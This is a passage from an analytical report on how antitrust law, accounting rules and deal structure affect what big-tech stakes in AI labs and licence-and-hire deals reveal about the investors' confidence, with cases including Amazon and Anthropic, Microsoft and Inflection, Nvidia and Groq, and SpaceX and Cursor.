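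Herding can't explain Microsoft's early investment, since Microsoft had nobody to copy. It also doesn't fully explain the investments by the companies the FTC studied, which received confidential data about the labs and could form their own views. Shareholders didn't always reward managers for joining in, either. In early 2026, Microsoft's shares had fallen nearly 14% since its latest earnings report, and The Information reported that investors had grown more worried about its dependence on OpenAI.

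### Apple in 1997 and ASML in 2012

In August 1997 Microsoft bought non-voting shares in Apple for $150 million, a little over 1% of Microsoft's annual sales. Apple lost more than $1 billion that year. In the same agreement, Microsoft promised to keep making Office for Apple's computers for five years, Apple made Microsoft's Internet Explorer its default web browser, and the two companies settled a patent dispute. Microsoft was then competing with Netscape for control of the browser market, so the agreement had clear strategic value.

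By 2003, Microsoft had sold the Apple shares it bought in 1997. If it had kept them, they would have been worth more than $100 billion by the end of 2020. Anyone who took the investment as a sign that Apple would become very valuable would have been right about Apple, but probably wrong about what Microsoft expected. Similarly, if a stake in an AI lab becomes very valuable, that doesn't show that the buyer expected it to.

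In 2012 three competing chipmakers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, bought a combined 23% of ASML, a Dutch maker of machines that print circuit patterns on chips. They paid about €3.85 billion for the shares, which normally carried no votes. They also promised about €1.38 billion towards ASML's research, mainly to speed up the development of machines that used extreme ultraviolet light and machines for larger silicon wafers. ASML returned the money from the shares to its other shareholders, so only the €1.38 billion was new money for research.

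The three companies were rivals, but each needed better machines and could benefit even if the others got them too. They backed extreme ultraviolet machines, which chipmakers began using for mass production several years later, and larger wafers, which the industry shelved. TSMC sold its whole stake in 2015 and Samsung sold half of its own in 2016, before chipmakers were using the new machines in mass production. Both seem to have wanted the machines more than a long-term share of ASML's profits.

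The ASML deals are easier to interpret than the AI deals because the chipmakers paid for the research separately. The €1.38 billion bought no shares, so it directly indicates what faster development was worth to them. Amazon's $50 billion for OpenAI was a single investment made alongside commercial agreements, so outsiders have to estimate how much of it paid for the shares.

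## Allowing for antitrust law

Google held 14% of Anthropic in early 2025 and could not own more than 15%, according to court filings described in Android Police's *Court documents show Google is heavily invested in AI startup Anthropic*. The size of the stake therefore doesn't show whether Google wanted more. Caps like this are often meant to reduce antitrust risk. Governments can block or undo deals that reduce competition, and companies can make that less likely by keeping their stakes small and giving up voting rights. Before treating a stake as a measure of confidence, an analyst has to find out how much the investor could have bought.

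### When a stake counts as a merger

In the US, the Clayton Act of 1914 bans buying any amount of a company's stock if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the chemicals company du Pont had broken the law by holding 23% of General Motors, because the stake had helped it win the carmaker's orders for paint and fabric. A cloud provider that owns part of a lab is also a supplier with a stake in its customer. The Act exempts shares bought solely for investment, provided the owner doesn't use them to reduce competition, which gives investors a reason to avoid taking voting rights and board seats.

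A separate US rule requires companies to notify the government before buying voting shares worth more than about $134 million, though passive investors can hold up to 10% without reporting. Non-voting shares don't count, nor do convertible notes until the holder exchanges them for voting shares. Amazon's Anthropic shares generally gain votes only when Amazon sells them, so it can hold them indefinitely without having to report them under this rule.

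The reporting rule is different for a limited liability company, which OpenAI's profit-making arm was until 2025. A buyer has to report only if it gains a right to at least half of the profits, or half of the assets if the company closes. Microsoft's reported share of OpenAI's profits was 49%. Microsoft may have had other reasons to stop there, but a share so close to the legal threshold probably doesn't show how enthusiastic it was about OpenAI.

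The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a deal that falls short of control if it gives one company "material influence" over another's policy. Under its guidance, more than 25% of the votes is normally enough, and the CMA may examine any stake of 15% or more. It can look at smaller stakes if the investor also has a board seat or another way to influence the company. The target company's UK sales must also exceed £100 million (£70 million until the end of 2024), unless the two companies together supply at least a quarter of some product in the UK.

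The European Commission can review only deals that give a company lasting control, which EU law defines as "decisive influence". For example, the Commission blocked the Irish airline Ryanair's bid for another Irish airline, Aer Lingus, in 2007, but had no power to make Ryanair sell the large minority stake it already held. The UK authorities later decided that this stake, by then 29.8%, gave Ryanair material influence, and in 2013 they ordered Ryanair to cut it to 5%.

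These rules explain much of the design of the AI deals. Non-voting shares don't count towards a voting threshold. An investor without a board seat has less influence over the lab's plans and knows less about them, and it avoids breaching a US ban on one person serving as a director of two competitors. A cap keeps a stake from growing past a threshold when convertible notes turn into shares.

### What the regulators decided

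Regulators have examined all three of the large early partnerships, and none has ordered a company to change one.

| Deal | Authority and date | Reason for closing the case |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–OpenAI | European Commission, June 2024 | Microsoft had not gained lasting control |
| Amazon–Anthropic | CMA, September 2024 | Anthropic's UK sales and the companies' share of supply were too small |
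| Google–Anthropic | CMA, November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
| Microsoft–OpenAI | CMA, March 2025 | Microsoft had held material influence since 2019 and had not moved up to control |
| Amazon–Anthropic | Cade (Brazil), September 2026 | Too little revenue in Brazil, and no joint venture |

The reasons for the decisions matter more than the outcomes. The CMA found that the investor had little influence only in the Google case. It took 15 months over Microsoft and OpenAI, and it gave weight to changes in January 2025 that made OpenAI less dependent on Microsoft for computing. A senior CMA official warned against reading the decision as a clean bill of health for the partnership. The decision also gave Microsoft a clear reason not to seek more power over OpenAI, since the CMA could review a move from influence to control as a new event.

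The UK's reason for closing the Amazon case probably no longer applies. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by thezvi, so its UK sales would pass £100 million if they were only about 3% of the total. If Amazon gained more influence over Anthropic now, it could expect closer scrutiny from the CMA than in 2024.

Gazeta's *Cade arquiva investigação sobre parceria Amazon-Anthropic para IA generativa* reports that Brazil's competition authority closed its investigation of the partnership between Amazon and Anthropic. José Levi Mello do Amaral Jr., who led the case, found no shared budget, jointly owned assets, joint pricing or common decision-making body. He nevertheless concluded that the partnership had moved progressively closer to a joint venture, and said that the authority could examine later changes.

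Microsoft's observer seat at OpenAI shows that an investor can give up influence over a lab without losing confidence in it. Microsoft took the seat, which let it attend board meetings but not vote, after OpenAI's board fired and rehired Sam Altman in November 2023. It gave the seat up in July 2024, saying that the new board had made enough progress for the role to be unnecessary. The European Commission had announced less than two weeks earlier that it would ask more questions about the partnership's exclusivity, and the CMA and FTC inquiries were still open. Microsoft never said that regulators were the reason, but the timing suggests they were. Three months later, it invested in OpenAI again.

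### American enforcement up to late 2026

In November 2024 the US Justice Department, which had won its case that Google held an illegal monopoly in online search, proposed that a court make Google sell its stakes in AI companies that might compete with search. Anthropic objected. In March 2025 the department dropped the proposal, citing the risk of unintended consequences in a changing industry, and instead asked for advance notice of Google's future AI investments. Had the court ordered the sale, Google would have had to give up its stake in Anthropic even if its view of the company had not changed.

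The judge's final order, in September 2025, was milder. Google had to share some search data and could not sign exclusive distribution deals for its search or AI products, but it kept Chrome and Android, as Verdict's *US government appeals remedy in Google search antitrust case* reported. Both sides appealed. They have asked the appeals court to hear arguments as soon as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

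The FTC's staff study of the partnerships has findings on cloud spending that bear on circular financing, but it explicitly made no judgement about whether anyone had broken the law. Two Republican commissioners voted to publish it in January 2025 but dissented from its section on possible harms. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, called that section speculation, because the study had been quick and covered only three partnerships, and advised readers to skip it or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Holyoak (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, shared these concerns and added that agreements between such companies might restrict free speech.

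Neither statement endorsed the deals. Ferguson, whom President Trump made chairman three days later, also wrote that the FTC must ensure that large technology companies "do not control AI innovators in order to blunt any potential competitive threats". A lawyer advising Amazon or Google could reasonably have concluded that minority stakes would be fairly safe under the new chairman but taking control of a lab would not.

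The FTC has since turned to other matters. It is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the agency would soon demand information from them. The inquiry concerns risks to consumers, not the partnerships, according to *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026). *2 Microsoft Matters Could Help Shape AI Antitrust Outlook* (Kim, 2026) describes another FTC inquiry, into whether Microsoft uses licensing terms and the AI features in its office software to lock in customers. The Justice Department's abandoned proposal about Google's stakes is the only public request by either agency that a court undo an investment in an AI lab.

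A forced sale looks less likely than it did in 2024, given the antitrust agencies' record in other cases. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported that by September 2026 the Justice Department and the FTC had failed in all three of their attempts to break up large technology companies, though trials against Amazon and Apple were still ahead. If antitrust were the only thing keeping stakes small, weaker enforcement should have led investors to relax their limits, but Amazon turned down a chance to do so in November.

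### How a 12% cap fits a 14.7% holding

Before Anthropic listed, it projected in its amended prospectus that Amazon would hold 14.7% of the company, though the final figure was 14.6%. Yet Mint and others reported from the same filings that Amazon's ownership could not exceed 12%. Asianet Newsable quoted the filing's statement that Amazon "has elected not to waive" that cap, which most readers would think a 14.7% stake exceeded.

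The most likely explanation is that the two percentages use different totals. Asianet Newsable reported that Amazon would hold 1.92 billion shares. If that is 14.7% of the company, the total is about 13.1 billion shares, and if it is exactly 12%, the total is 16 billion. The larger total could be a fully diluted count, which adds shares that don't exist yet but that people, such as employees with stock options and lenders with convertible notes, have a right to receive.

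The arithmetic supports this. A fully diluted total of 16 billion needs about 2.9 billion shares that did not yet exist. Converting all of Amazon's remaining notes would create nearly 1.6 billion of them and bring its holding to 3.48 billion. The other 1.4 billion or so would have to come from staff options and other lenders' notes, which is plausible for a company that pays its staff partly in stock.

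Counting shares before the listing can't explain the gap between Amazon's 14.7% holding and the 12% cap. The listing and the accompanying private sale added more than 1.1 billion shares, so the same holding would have been about 16% of the earlier total. The cap might instead limit only the shares Amazon gets by converting notes, not those it bought outright. That would also allow a 14.7% holding, but its close match to 12% of the fully diluted total would then be a coincidence. Either way, the share total used for the cap is an inference.

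The cap does not limit how much Amazon can gain, because the notes it kept rise in value with Anthropic's shares. Google has a similar cap of 14.99%, which it had not reached at the listing, according to Infobae's *Amazon y Google controlarán juntos cerca del 30% del capital de Anthropic* (2026). Amazon and Google own similar amounts of stock, but Amazon's notes raise its exposure to 23.6% of the company.

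### How a ceiling hides what the investor wanted

An investor facing a cap holds the smaller of the stake it wants and the stake it is allowed. Suppose three cloud providers want 5%, 20% and 60% of a lab, and each is capped at 15%. They end up with 5%, 15% and 15%. The 5% stake still shows how much its owner wanted. The two 15% stakes show only that their owners wanted at least that much, even though one wanted three times as much as the other.

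A ceiling on an investor's stake also limits how much money it can put in, especially when the lab's valuation is low. A 15% ceiling allows an investment of $3 billion in a lab worth $20 billion, and $150 billion in a lab worth $1 trillion. The fiftyfold increase could look like growing confidence, though the investor may have wanted the largest possible stake all along. So the small size of the early investments in Anthropic is poor evidence that Amazon and Google doubted it, and part of the later growth in the sums reflects the lab's higher valuation.

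A cap on a company's stake limits how many shares it buys but doesn't make it overpay for them, so the price per share and the break-even probability that follows from it are still evidence of expected returns. A stake far below any legal limit is also informative, because the limit can't be the reason it isn't bigger. Nvidia's stake of about 4% in OpenAI and Amazon's of about 5% are examples, though OpenAI also had a limited number of shares to sell. Google's choice at Anthropic's listing is harder to interpret. Its cap left room to buy roughly $17 billion more in shares at the listing price, but its option covered only $10 billion, which it used in full.

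Legal risk can also raise the break-even probability. Suppose an investor sees a 20% chance that a regulator will force it to sell before the lab's fate is known. If it would get its money back, the break-even probability doesn't change, because the forced sale neither gains nor loses anything. If it would get back only half, ignoring interest, the remaining 80% of cases have to make up the loss:

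**0.8 × p × X + 0.2 × 0.5 × I = I, so p = 1.125 × I / X**

Allowing for antitrust law raises a break-even probability of 40% to 45%, so an investor that goes ahead must be slightly more confident than the simple formula implies. Antitrust law can therefore make a stake look like weaker evidence of the investor's confidence than it is, whereas strategic value usually makes it look like stronger evidence.

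Antitrust law may also explain why a company bought a minority stake instead of a whole lab. Nvidia abandoned its purchase of Arm, a chip designer, in February 2022, after the FTC sued to block it and British and European regulators opened investigations. A cloud company that wanted to own a leading lab outright would expect a similar fight. FTC staff found that the partnerships left open the possibility that the cloud providers could fully acquire the labs later, so a stake might be as much of the lab as the investor could buy at the time, or it might equally be all the investor ever wanted.

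### Labs that want independence, investors that avoid losses

Anthropic's founders may have insisted on non-voting shares for their own reasons. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO: Who owns the company and who really calls the shots?* explains that they together hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, and that an independent trust elects most of the board. Anthropic also sells its models through Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If one of them controlled it, the other two might hesitate to promote its products or trust it with their customers' data.

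Under this structure, Amazon gave up little by accepting non-voting shares, because voting shares would have given it only about 7% of the votes. A confident investor could therefore plausibly have accepted the same terms without a legal reason to do so.

Accounting may also have shaped the deals. Under US rules, an investor that can influence a company without controlling it must usually include its share of that company's profits and losses in its own results. Accountants presume such influence once an investor holds 20% of the votes. An investor that has control must normally add in all of the company's revenue, costs and debts. If a lab loses $10 billion in a year, an investor with 14% and no influence records none of the loss. An investor with 25% of the votes takes $2.5 billion off its own profit. A controlling owner with 51% reports the full $10 billion, then allots 49% of it to the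 other shareholders.

Microsoft's share of OpenAI's losses cut its net income by $3.1 billion in the quarter ending September 2025. Amazon has mostly reported gains on its Anthropic shares and notes because it values them at what they would sell for. A company whose shareholders watch its quarterly profits would prefer Amazon's position.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Each explanation leads to different expectations about the terms of a deal and what the investor does later.

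| Reason for the small or non-voting stake | What one would expect to see |
|---|---|
| Antitrust law | Limits just under legal thresholds, applied to competitors and suppliers but not to financial investors |
| The lab's independence | Limits on anyone who might gain sway, which only the lab can lift |
| The investor's accounts | A stake below 20% of the votes, with less concern once the lab is profitable |
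| Limited confidence | A stake well under the cap, and no extra exposure through notes or other contracts |

Google's 14.99% cap fits the antitrust explanation best. It is just below the 15% at which the CMA may take an interest, and nothing in the accounting rules or Anthropic's founding aims would produce that number. The voting restriction also applies to the holder rather than the share, since an outsider who buys a share from Amazon generally gets a vote. That could be meant to avoid antitrust scrutiny, but it would also suit a lab that is wary of its rivals. And thezvi notes that a public benefit fund will hold the same class of shares so that it doesn't vote, which is unlikely to be because of antitrust law.

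Amazon's cap seems to have served Amazon's own interests. The filing's wording implies that Amazon could have lifted the limit, and founders who relied on it to protect their independence probably would not have given Amazon that power. However, the 12% figure matches none of the main legal or accounting thresholds, so it may be a compromise or a margin of safety.

It is harder to tell whether antitrust law or accounting better explains the cap. Anthropic's operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 should have made Amazon less reluctant to report a share of its results, yet Amazon kept the cap. But Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year, mostly because its convertible notes had become more expensive to settle as its value rose. Amazon's accountants might not have wanted to report any of that loss, even though little of it was cash.

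Internal memos could settle the question if they showed who asked for each limit and what the other side got in return. But those memos may never become public, because companies can usually keep legal advice out of court. Rijo also reports that Anthropic blacked out large parts of the commercial contracts it published. So a lack of documents about antitrust would be weak evidence that it played no part.

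How Amazon handles its notes may reveal more than anything it wrote. If it sells shares once the sale restrictions end and converts notes to replace them, its stake will stay near the cap while its total exposure falls, and the headline percentage will not show the sale. If it waives the cap and keeps everything, that would suggest that the legal or accounting worry had faded and that Amazon still wanted the shares. The combined total of its stock and notes, which represent 3.48 billion shares, is therefore a better measure of its exposure than the headline percentage.

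## Reading acquisitions and licence-and-hire deals

When Microsoft invested in OpenAI, OpenAI's researchers stayed where they were. In its March 2024 deal with Inflection, a smaller lab, Microsoft hired nearly the whole team and bought no shares. The payoff from a licence-and-hire deal like this doesn't depend on what the lab later sells for, since Microsoft would still have had the researchers if Inflection had gone bankrupt the next year. To calculate a break-even probability for such a deal, an analyst would need to know what the team and technology are worth to the buyer, which is much harder to estimate than the price of a share.

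A full acquisition is easier to interpret in some ways. The buyer's stake has no cap, and the buyer earns no cloud revenue from the lab because it is supplying computing to itself.

### How a licence-and-hire deal works

The best public description of one of these deals is the UK Competition and Markets Authority's 2024 decision, *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection*, which lists the deal's parts but redacts the sums.

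First, Microsoft offered jobs to Inflection's staff, and almost all of them moved, including two of the three founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Second, Microsoft paid for a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology, so Inflection could still use the technology and license it to others. Third, Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders to give up any legal claims over the hiring. Microsoft also increased an existing line of credit to Inflection and lent some of the hired engineers back to it for a transition period.

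In a licence-and-hire deal, the buyer pays licence fees to the company, which can pass them to its shareholders through a dividend or share buyback. Founders usually own shares, so they can receive some of this money and then a salary as the buyer's employees. Microsoft had invested in Inflection before their deal, so some of its payment may have come back to it.

A licence-and-hire deal leaves behind a company without most of its staff. Inflection appointed a new chief executive and turned from its consumer chatbot, Pi, to selling AI to businesses. Windsurf, a coding start-up, lost its chief executive and several researchers to Google in July 2025, and its competitor Cognition bought the rest of the company within days. Mondaq's *US Antitrust Regulators Concerned With “acqui-hiring” In The Tech Sector* calls the remaining company "effectively a shell company". That is too strong for Windsurf,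 which still had customers and a product to sell.

Buyers rarely disclose what they paid, so most of the prices and valuations below come from press reports at the time of each deal. The price Nvidia paid comes from its accounts.

| Deal | Form | Price | Company's previous valuation | Regulators | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft–Inflection (March 2024) | Licence and hire | About $0.65bn | $4bn | CMA ruled it a merger and cleared it; EU dropped the case | Suleyman became head of Microsoft AI |
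| Amazon–Adept (June 2024) | Licence and hire | About $0.33bn | About $1bn | FTC reportedly asked Amazon for details | The team launched an AI agent, Nova Act, in March 2025 |
| Google–Character.AI (August 2024) | Licence and hire | About $2.7bn | $1bn | Justice Department reportedly opened an inquiry | Founder Noam Shazeer became a technical leader of Gemini |
| Meta–Scale AI (June 2025) | 49% stake, plus hiring | $14.3bn | $13.8bn | No known challenge | Founder Alexandr Wang became Meta's chief AI officer |
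| Google–Windsurf (July 2025) | Licence and hire | $2.4bn | $1.25bn | No known challenge | Google released a coding tool, Antigravity, in November 2025 |
| Nvidia–Groq (December 2025) | Licence and hire | $17bn | $6.9bn | No known challenge | A Groq-based product was in full production by August 2026 |
| SpaceX–Cursor (August 2026) | Full acquisition, paid in shares | $60bn | $29.3bn | Closed two months after the formal agreement | The two had already released a joint model, Grok 4.5 |

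Meta's deal with Scale, which prepares training data for AI labs, combined a minority stake with a hire. Meta bought 49% of the company at a valuation of about $29 billion and hired its founder, Alexandr Wang. Soon afterwards, Google and OpenAI, both Scale customers, were reported to be cutting back their work with it. Meta must have known that its rivals might not want to share their plans with a company it half owned. It invested anyway, so it probably cared more about Wang, the staff he brought and Scale's work for Meta than about Scale's profits.

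### What the price pays for

The price of one of these deals can cover people, technology, time saved and keeping the team away from a rival. Outsiders usually can't tell how much of the price went to each, but Nvidia's accounts for its deal with Groq, which designs chips for running AI models, give a partial breakdown.

NVIDIA's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) records $13 billion paid when the deal closed and $4 billion due within a year. By late July 2026, all but $986 million had been paid, according to a later filing (NVIDIA, 2026). NVIDIA bought no shares, products or customer contracts. It valued the technology at $2.5 billion, based on what it would cost to recreate. The other $14.4 billion, about 85% of the total, is goodwill, the amount a buyer pays beyond the value of the assets it can identify. NVIDIA attributes this mainly to the workforce and to future development of the technology.

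If Nvidia could have rebuilt the technology for $2.5 billion, it paid most of the $17 billion for something else, likely time. If the deal got Nvidia a competitive product two years sooner, the extra $14.4 billion was worth paying as long as each of those years brought at least $7.2 billion in extra profit, ignoring interest. That is about 6% of the $120 billion profit Nvidia made in the year to January 2026. Nvidia could easily have expected that gain without expecting anything extraordinary from AI beyond the business it already had.

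Goodwill, though, is whatever part of the price is left after counting identifiable assets, so it also includes any overpayment and anything Nvidia paid to keep Groq from a competitor. The part that reflects the value of Groq's staff is an unusual asset, because a company can't own them. Nvidia's ordinary share awards generally vest over four years. If Groq's engineers have similar terms, they have good reason to stay for about that long and less reason afterwards.

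*Startup Acquisitions (2023)* models what it calls talent hoarding, in which one of two competing firms buys a start-up for its staff, mainly to keep the other from hiring them and becoming a stronger competitor. As an invented example, suppose a team would add $300 million to the buyer's profits, but would reduce them by $500 million if it joined a rival. The buyer should be willing to pay up to $800 million, of which $300 million is the value of the team's own work and $500 million is the loss the buyer avoids by keeping the team from the rival.

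### Price per person

Commentators often divide the price of these deals by the number of people hired. According to press reports, Inflection had about 70 staff and Microsoft paid about $650 million, or roughly $9.3 million a person. CNA's *Exclusive-Microsoft eyeing startup deals for life after OpenAI* reported in May 2026 that AI researchers can easily command tens of millions of dollars, so this figure doesn't look outlandish.

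The $9.3 million average is neither what each employee received nor what each cost Microsoft, because the money went to Inflection and its shareholders and Microsoft paid the staff separately. The average also hides large differences in how much Microsoft valued each employee. If it cared mostly about ten of the 70, it paid about $65 million for each of them and very little for the rest.

Reports put the licence fee in the contract at about $620 million and the waiver of legal claims over hiring at about $30 million. Counting only the waiver as the price of the people gives about $430,000 each, far less than counting the whole payment. These labels are a poor guide to what Microsoft wanted, because a buyer worried about merger law has a reason to call most of the payment a licence fee. Microsoft told the CMA that it had no interest in a second chatbot or in Pi's users, which suggests that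 it wanted the team more than the product.

### What a purchase says about the buyer's own research

When a company buys a team, it expects that building the same thing itself would be slower, more expensive or less likely to work. Buyers occasionally admit this openly, though doing so can be damaging. SpaceX bought Cursor, which makes a popular AI coding tool, a few months after taking over xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab. Musk said xAI lagged its rivals in coding, according to Business Standard's *SpaceX to take over AI Startup Cursor in $60 billion deal*. Engadget's *SpaceX is buying AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* reports that he also said xAI "was not built right" the first time, and that all 11 of his xAI co-founders have left. Meta made its deal with Scale two months after its Llama 4 models were poorly received.

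Google paid for Character.AI's founders even though it had one of the strongest research groups in the world. One of the founders, Noam Shazeer, had helped invent the transformer, the design behind today's language models, while working at Google, and had left after the company declined to release his chatbot. Google was rehiring him, so the deal is better evidence of how it had treated his project than of the quality of its research. Nvidia dominated AI chips when it made its deal with Groq, and lacked only one specialised kind.

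Microsoft's case is harder to interpret. Two people told Reuters that its contract with OpenAI had barred it from building a foundation model (a large general-purpose model) that could compete with OpenAI's. By 2026 the companies had loosened the contract, and Microsoft was looking for start-ups to buy, partly to help it build a leading model by 2027. A company freed from such a restriction would need to catch up even if its researchers were excellent.

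The $60 billion price of Cursor is weaker evidence of SpaceX's confidence than it looks, because SpaceX paid in its own shares. The shares amounted to about 2% of SpaceX, which the stock market valued at around $2.7 trillion in June. If Musk thought the market had overvalued SpaceX, paying in shares was cheaper than paying cash. In April, SpaceX had also negotiated a choice between buying Cursor for $60 billion and paying $10 billion for a partnership, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft explored buying Cursor before SpaceX lined up a $60 billion deal*, though Engadget describes the $10 billion as an investment. If SpaceX would have owed that money as a fee even without buying Cursor, the acquisition cost only $50 billion more. Cursor had been discussing a valuation of more than $50 billion with other investors, so SpaceX didn't need to be much more optimistic than they were.

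### Regulators and the form of the deal

The CMA concluded that a team and its know-how can count as a business even without other assets, so the Inflection deal was a merger under UK law. It cleared the deal because Pi had a very small share of chatbot use and had failed to build up its user numbers, and competitors could easily copy its features. The European Commission did not investigate the deal. Seven EU countries had asked it to, but they withdrew their requests after a court limited its power to review small mergers, according to Digital Watch's *EU will not investigate Microsoft-Inflection merger amid court decision*.

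US merger-reporting rules don't clearly cover a deal that pairs job offers with a non-exclusive licence, as Mondaq's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions In Tech Industry* explains, but antitrust agencies can still challenge one that didn't have to be reported. David Wong argues in a Yale Law Journal comment, summarised in National Law Review's *AI Acqui-Hires and Antitrust*, that skilled staff are an asset under the Clayton Act, so hiring a start-up's core team could be an illegal acquisition.

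FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson said in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine whether companies use licence-and-hire deals to avoid merger review. Omar Assefi, acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, has called the deals a "red flag". But as of late February there was little public guidance or litigation on them, according to *AI Acquihires Under Fire* (Sokler, 2026).

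Asianet Newsable's *US FTC To Reportedly Closely Review Big Tech Talent Deals From Startups* reported that Ferguson blamed the Biden administration's aggressive enforcement for the rise of these deals. If so, a buyer that hired a team might have preferred to own the whole company. Biden-era enforcement can't be the full explanation, because Google and Nvidia made their deals with Windsurf and Groq after Ferguson had taken over. Hiring a team is also quicker than a merger and lets the buyer avoid unwanted products and debts. Microsoft similarly told the CMA that buying all of Inflection would have brought no material benefits, but the CMA found that Microsoft's internal documents supported its account only "to an extent".

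Antitrust law can also stop a deal before anyone announces it. In spring 2026 Microsoft considered buying Cursor but backed away. Three people familiar with the matter said Microsoft feared that regulators would object because it already owned GitHub Copilot, a competing coding tool, according to a Reuters story carried by CNA. Copilot had 4.7 million paying subscribers earlier in the year, according to Quartz (2026). SpaceX announced its agreement with Cursor soon afterwards, but this doesn't show that it valued Cursor more highly than Microsoft did, since Microsoft may have wanted Cursor just as much but had a bigger legal problem. Lists of completed deals leave out cases like this, so they understate how much the largest companies were willing to spend.

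The account comes from anonymous sources and doesn't mention price. Someone inside Microsoft might also have preferred to blame regulators rather than admit that the company thought Cursor was too expensive.

### What a sale says about the seller

Founders know more about their lab than any outsider, so if they leave for a larger company, they may expect less from the lab than from the buyer. Inflection is the best example. It told investors and the public that it would build a personal AI for everyone, but its chatbot struggled to keep users, and the CMA thought it would have faced serious difficulty achieving its plans. Microsoft's payment was about 16% of the $4 billion at which investors had valued Inflection nine months earlier. Amazon's payment for Adept's technology was also well below Adept's last valuation, and less than the roughly $415 million it had raised, so both deals look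 like rescues.

In the later deals, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX agreed to prices or valuations of about two to nearly three times the sellers' previous valuations. These comparisons are rough, because a licence fee doesn't buy the whole company and the earlier valuations were up to 17 months old. But a founder who accepts double the previous valuation may still believe in the lab.

Founders also have more to lose than their investors. Suppose a founder owns 20% of a lab that has a 25% chance of becoming worth $10 billion and will otherwise be worth nothing. The lab's expected value is $2.5 billion, and the founder's share of that is $500 million. If a buyer offers $1.5 billion, the founder would get $300 million for certain. Many founders would sell, even though they believe the lab is worth two-thirds more than the offer.

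A venture capital fund can spread its risk over many companies, so its decision to sell should be better evidence about a lab's prospects than a founder's. But in a licence-and-hire deal, the fund may not have much choice. If the founders are about to leave, its shares could soon be worth very little, so it makes sense for the fund to accept a price it would otherwise have refused.

Access to computing is another reason to sell. Cursor told its users that joining SpaceX would give it the chips to build stronger models, according to Bloomberg's *Elon Musk's SpaceX gears up to take on rivals OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). It had been in talks to raise about $2 billion, which reportedly wouldn't have been enough to break even. Cursor's founders may well have doubted that an independent company could compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. But they took shares in SpaceX, which is spending heavily on AI,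 so they can hardly have been pessimistic about the technology. Suleyman, Shazeer and Wang also kept working on AI. Sales like these are evidence of doubts about whether small labs can afford to compete, but they provide very little evidence about whether AI will be profitable for the largest companies.

Reports of sales also leave out the founders who refused to sell. Cursor reportedly turned down two approaches from OpenAI before it agreed to join SpaceX. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, rejected Meta's attempt to buy Safe Superintelligence, the lab he started after leaving.

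### Buying a rival to shut it down

A buyer might also expect nothing from the company it buys. In *Killer Acquisitions* (2021), Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma tested whether drug companies buy potential competitors to stop their work. A company that already sells a treatment loses sales if a new drug replaces it, so the company may be better off if the new drug is never finished.

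The study tracked the development of more than 16,000 drug projects. Among acquired projects, it compared those that overlapped with something the buyer already had, meaning that they treated the same kind of disease by the same biological mechanism, with those that did not. After the purchase, overlapping projects were 23.4% less likely than the others to progress in a given year.

The gap between how often buyers dropped overlapping projects and other projects was larger where the buyer faced little competition and its own patents had years left to run, which is where it had the most profit to protect. This suggests that avoiding duplicate work was not the only reason for dropping them. Overlapping purchases were also unusually common just below the size at which companies had to report a deal to the US government.

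To estimate how many purchases were killer acquisitions, the study in effect assumed that the overlapping deals were a mix of ordinary purchases, which progress at the normal rate, and killer acquisitions, which never progress. Under that assumption, a shortfall of 23.4% implies that 23.4% of the overlapping deals were killer acquisitions. Overlapping deals were a little under a quarter of all acquisitions, so killer acquisitions were about 5.3% of the total. A second version of the estimate gives 7.4%.

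The finding only partly applies to AI. A patent stops other companies from making the same drug, so a buyer that shelves the drug removes the threat. AI labs have much less of this protection. Their staff can leave, and competitors could have copied many of the features Inflection was developing. The buyers have also mostly continued the work. Inflection's team carried on with its plans inside Microsoft, and NVIDIA had the Groq 3 LPX, a product built on Groq's technology, in full production eight months after the deal (NVIDIA, 2026).

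Buying a team to keep it idle is a closer parallel. FTC commissioner Mark Meador has warned that companies may hire talent "to preempt rivals from accessing it", calling this "buy and kill" for skilled labour. Drug trials leave public records, which let the study measure how often buyers stopped work on a project. Nobody keeps a similar record of what hired AI researchers do, so Meador's concern is much harder to test. An analyst could start by checking, a year or two after a deal, whether the hired team has released anything and how many of its members still work at the company.

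## Checking the reading against contracts and internal documents

Outsiders can rarely compare what they inferred from an investment with what the investor's executives wrote about it in private. Microsoft's investment in OpenAI is an exception, because Elon Musk's lawsuit made many of the executives' emails, memos and depositions public, and the US government's antitrust case against Google had already revealed one important email.

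An investor in an AI lab may believe that the lab's shares will rise, that demand for computing will grow, that AI will become extremely capable, or that a rival will pull ahead if the investor stays out. The private record up to 2019 fits a cautious reading of Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in OpenAI much better than it fits a bet on capability. The public statements could easily have suggested such a bet. When Microsoft announced the investment in July 2019, Altman said that AGI would be "the most important technological development in human history", and Nadella spoke in similar terms. But the price supported the cautious reading, because Microsoft needed only about a 5% chance of full success to break even, was risking a thousandth of its value, and was also getting a cloud customer and a licence to OpenAI's technology.

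### Emails from a reluctant supplier

Microsoft's earliest recorded interest in OpenAI concerned Amazon's involvement. Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, Nadella asked his team whether anyone had invited Microsoft to take part, and remarked that Amazon's cloud business "seems to have sneaked in there", GeekWire reported from the court filings. OpenAI's contract with Amazon came up for renewal the next year. Microsoft staff prepared slides in which they presented OpenAI as a well-known customer that Azure, Microsoft's cloud, could win, and noted that OpenAI, as a nonprofit, did not need to make a financial return. OpenAI switched to Azure after Altman negotiated $50 million of donated computing over three years.

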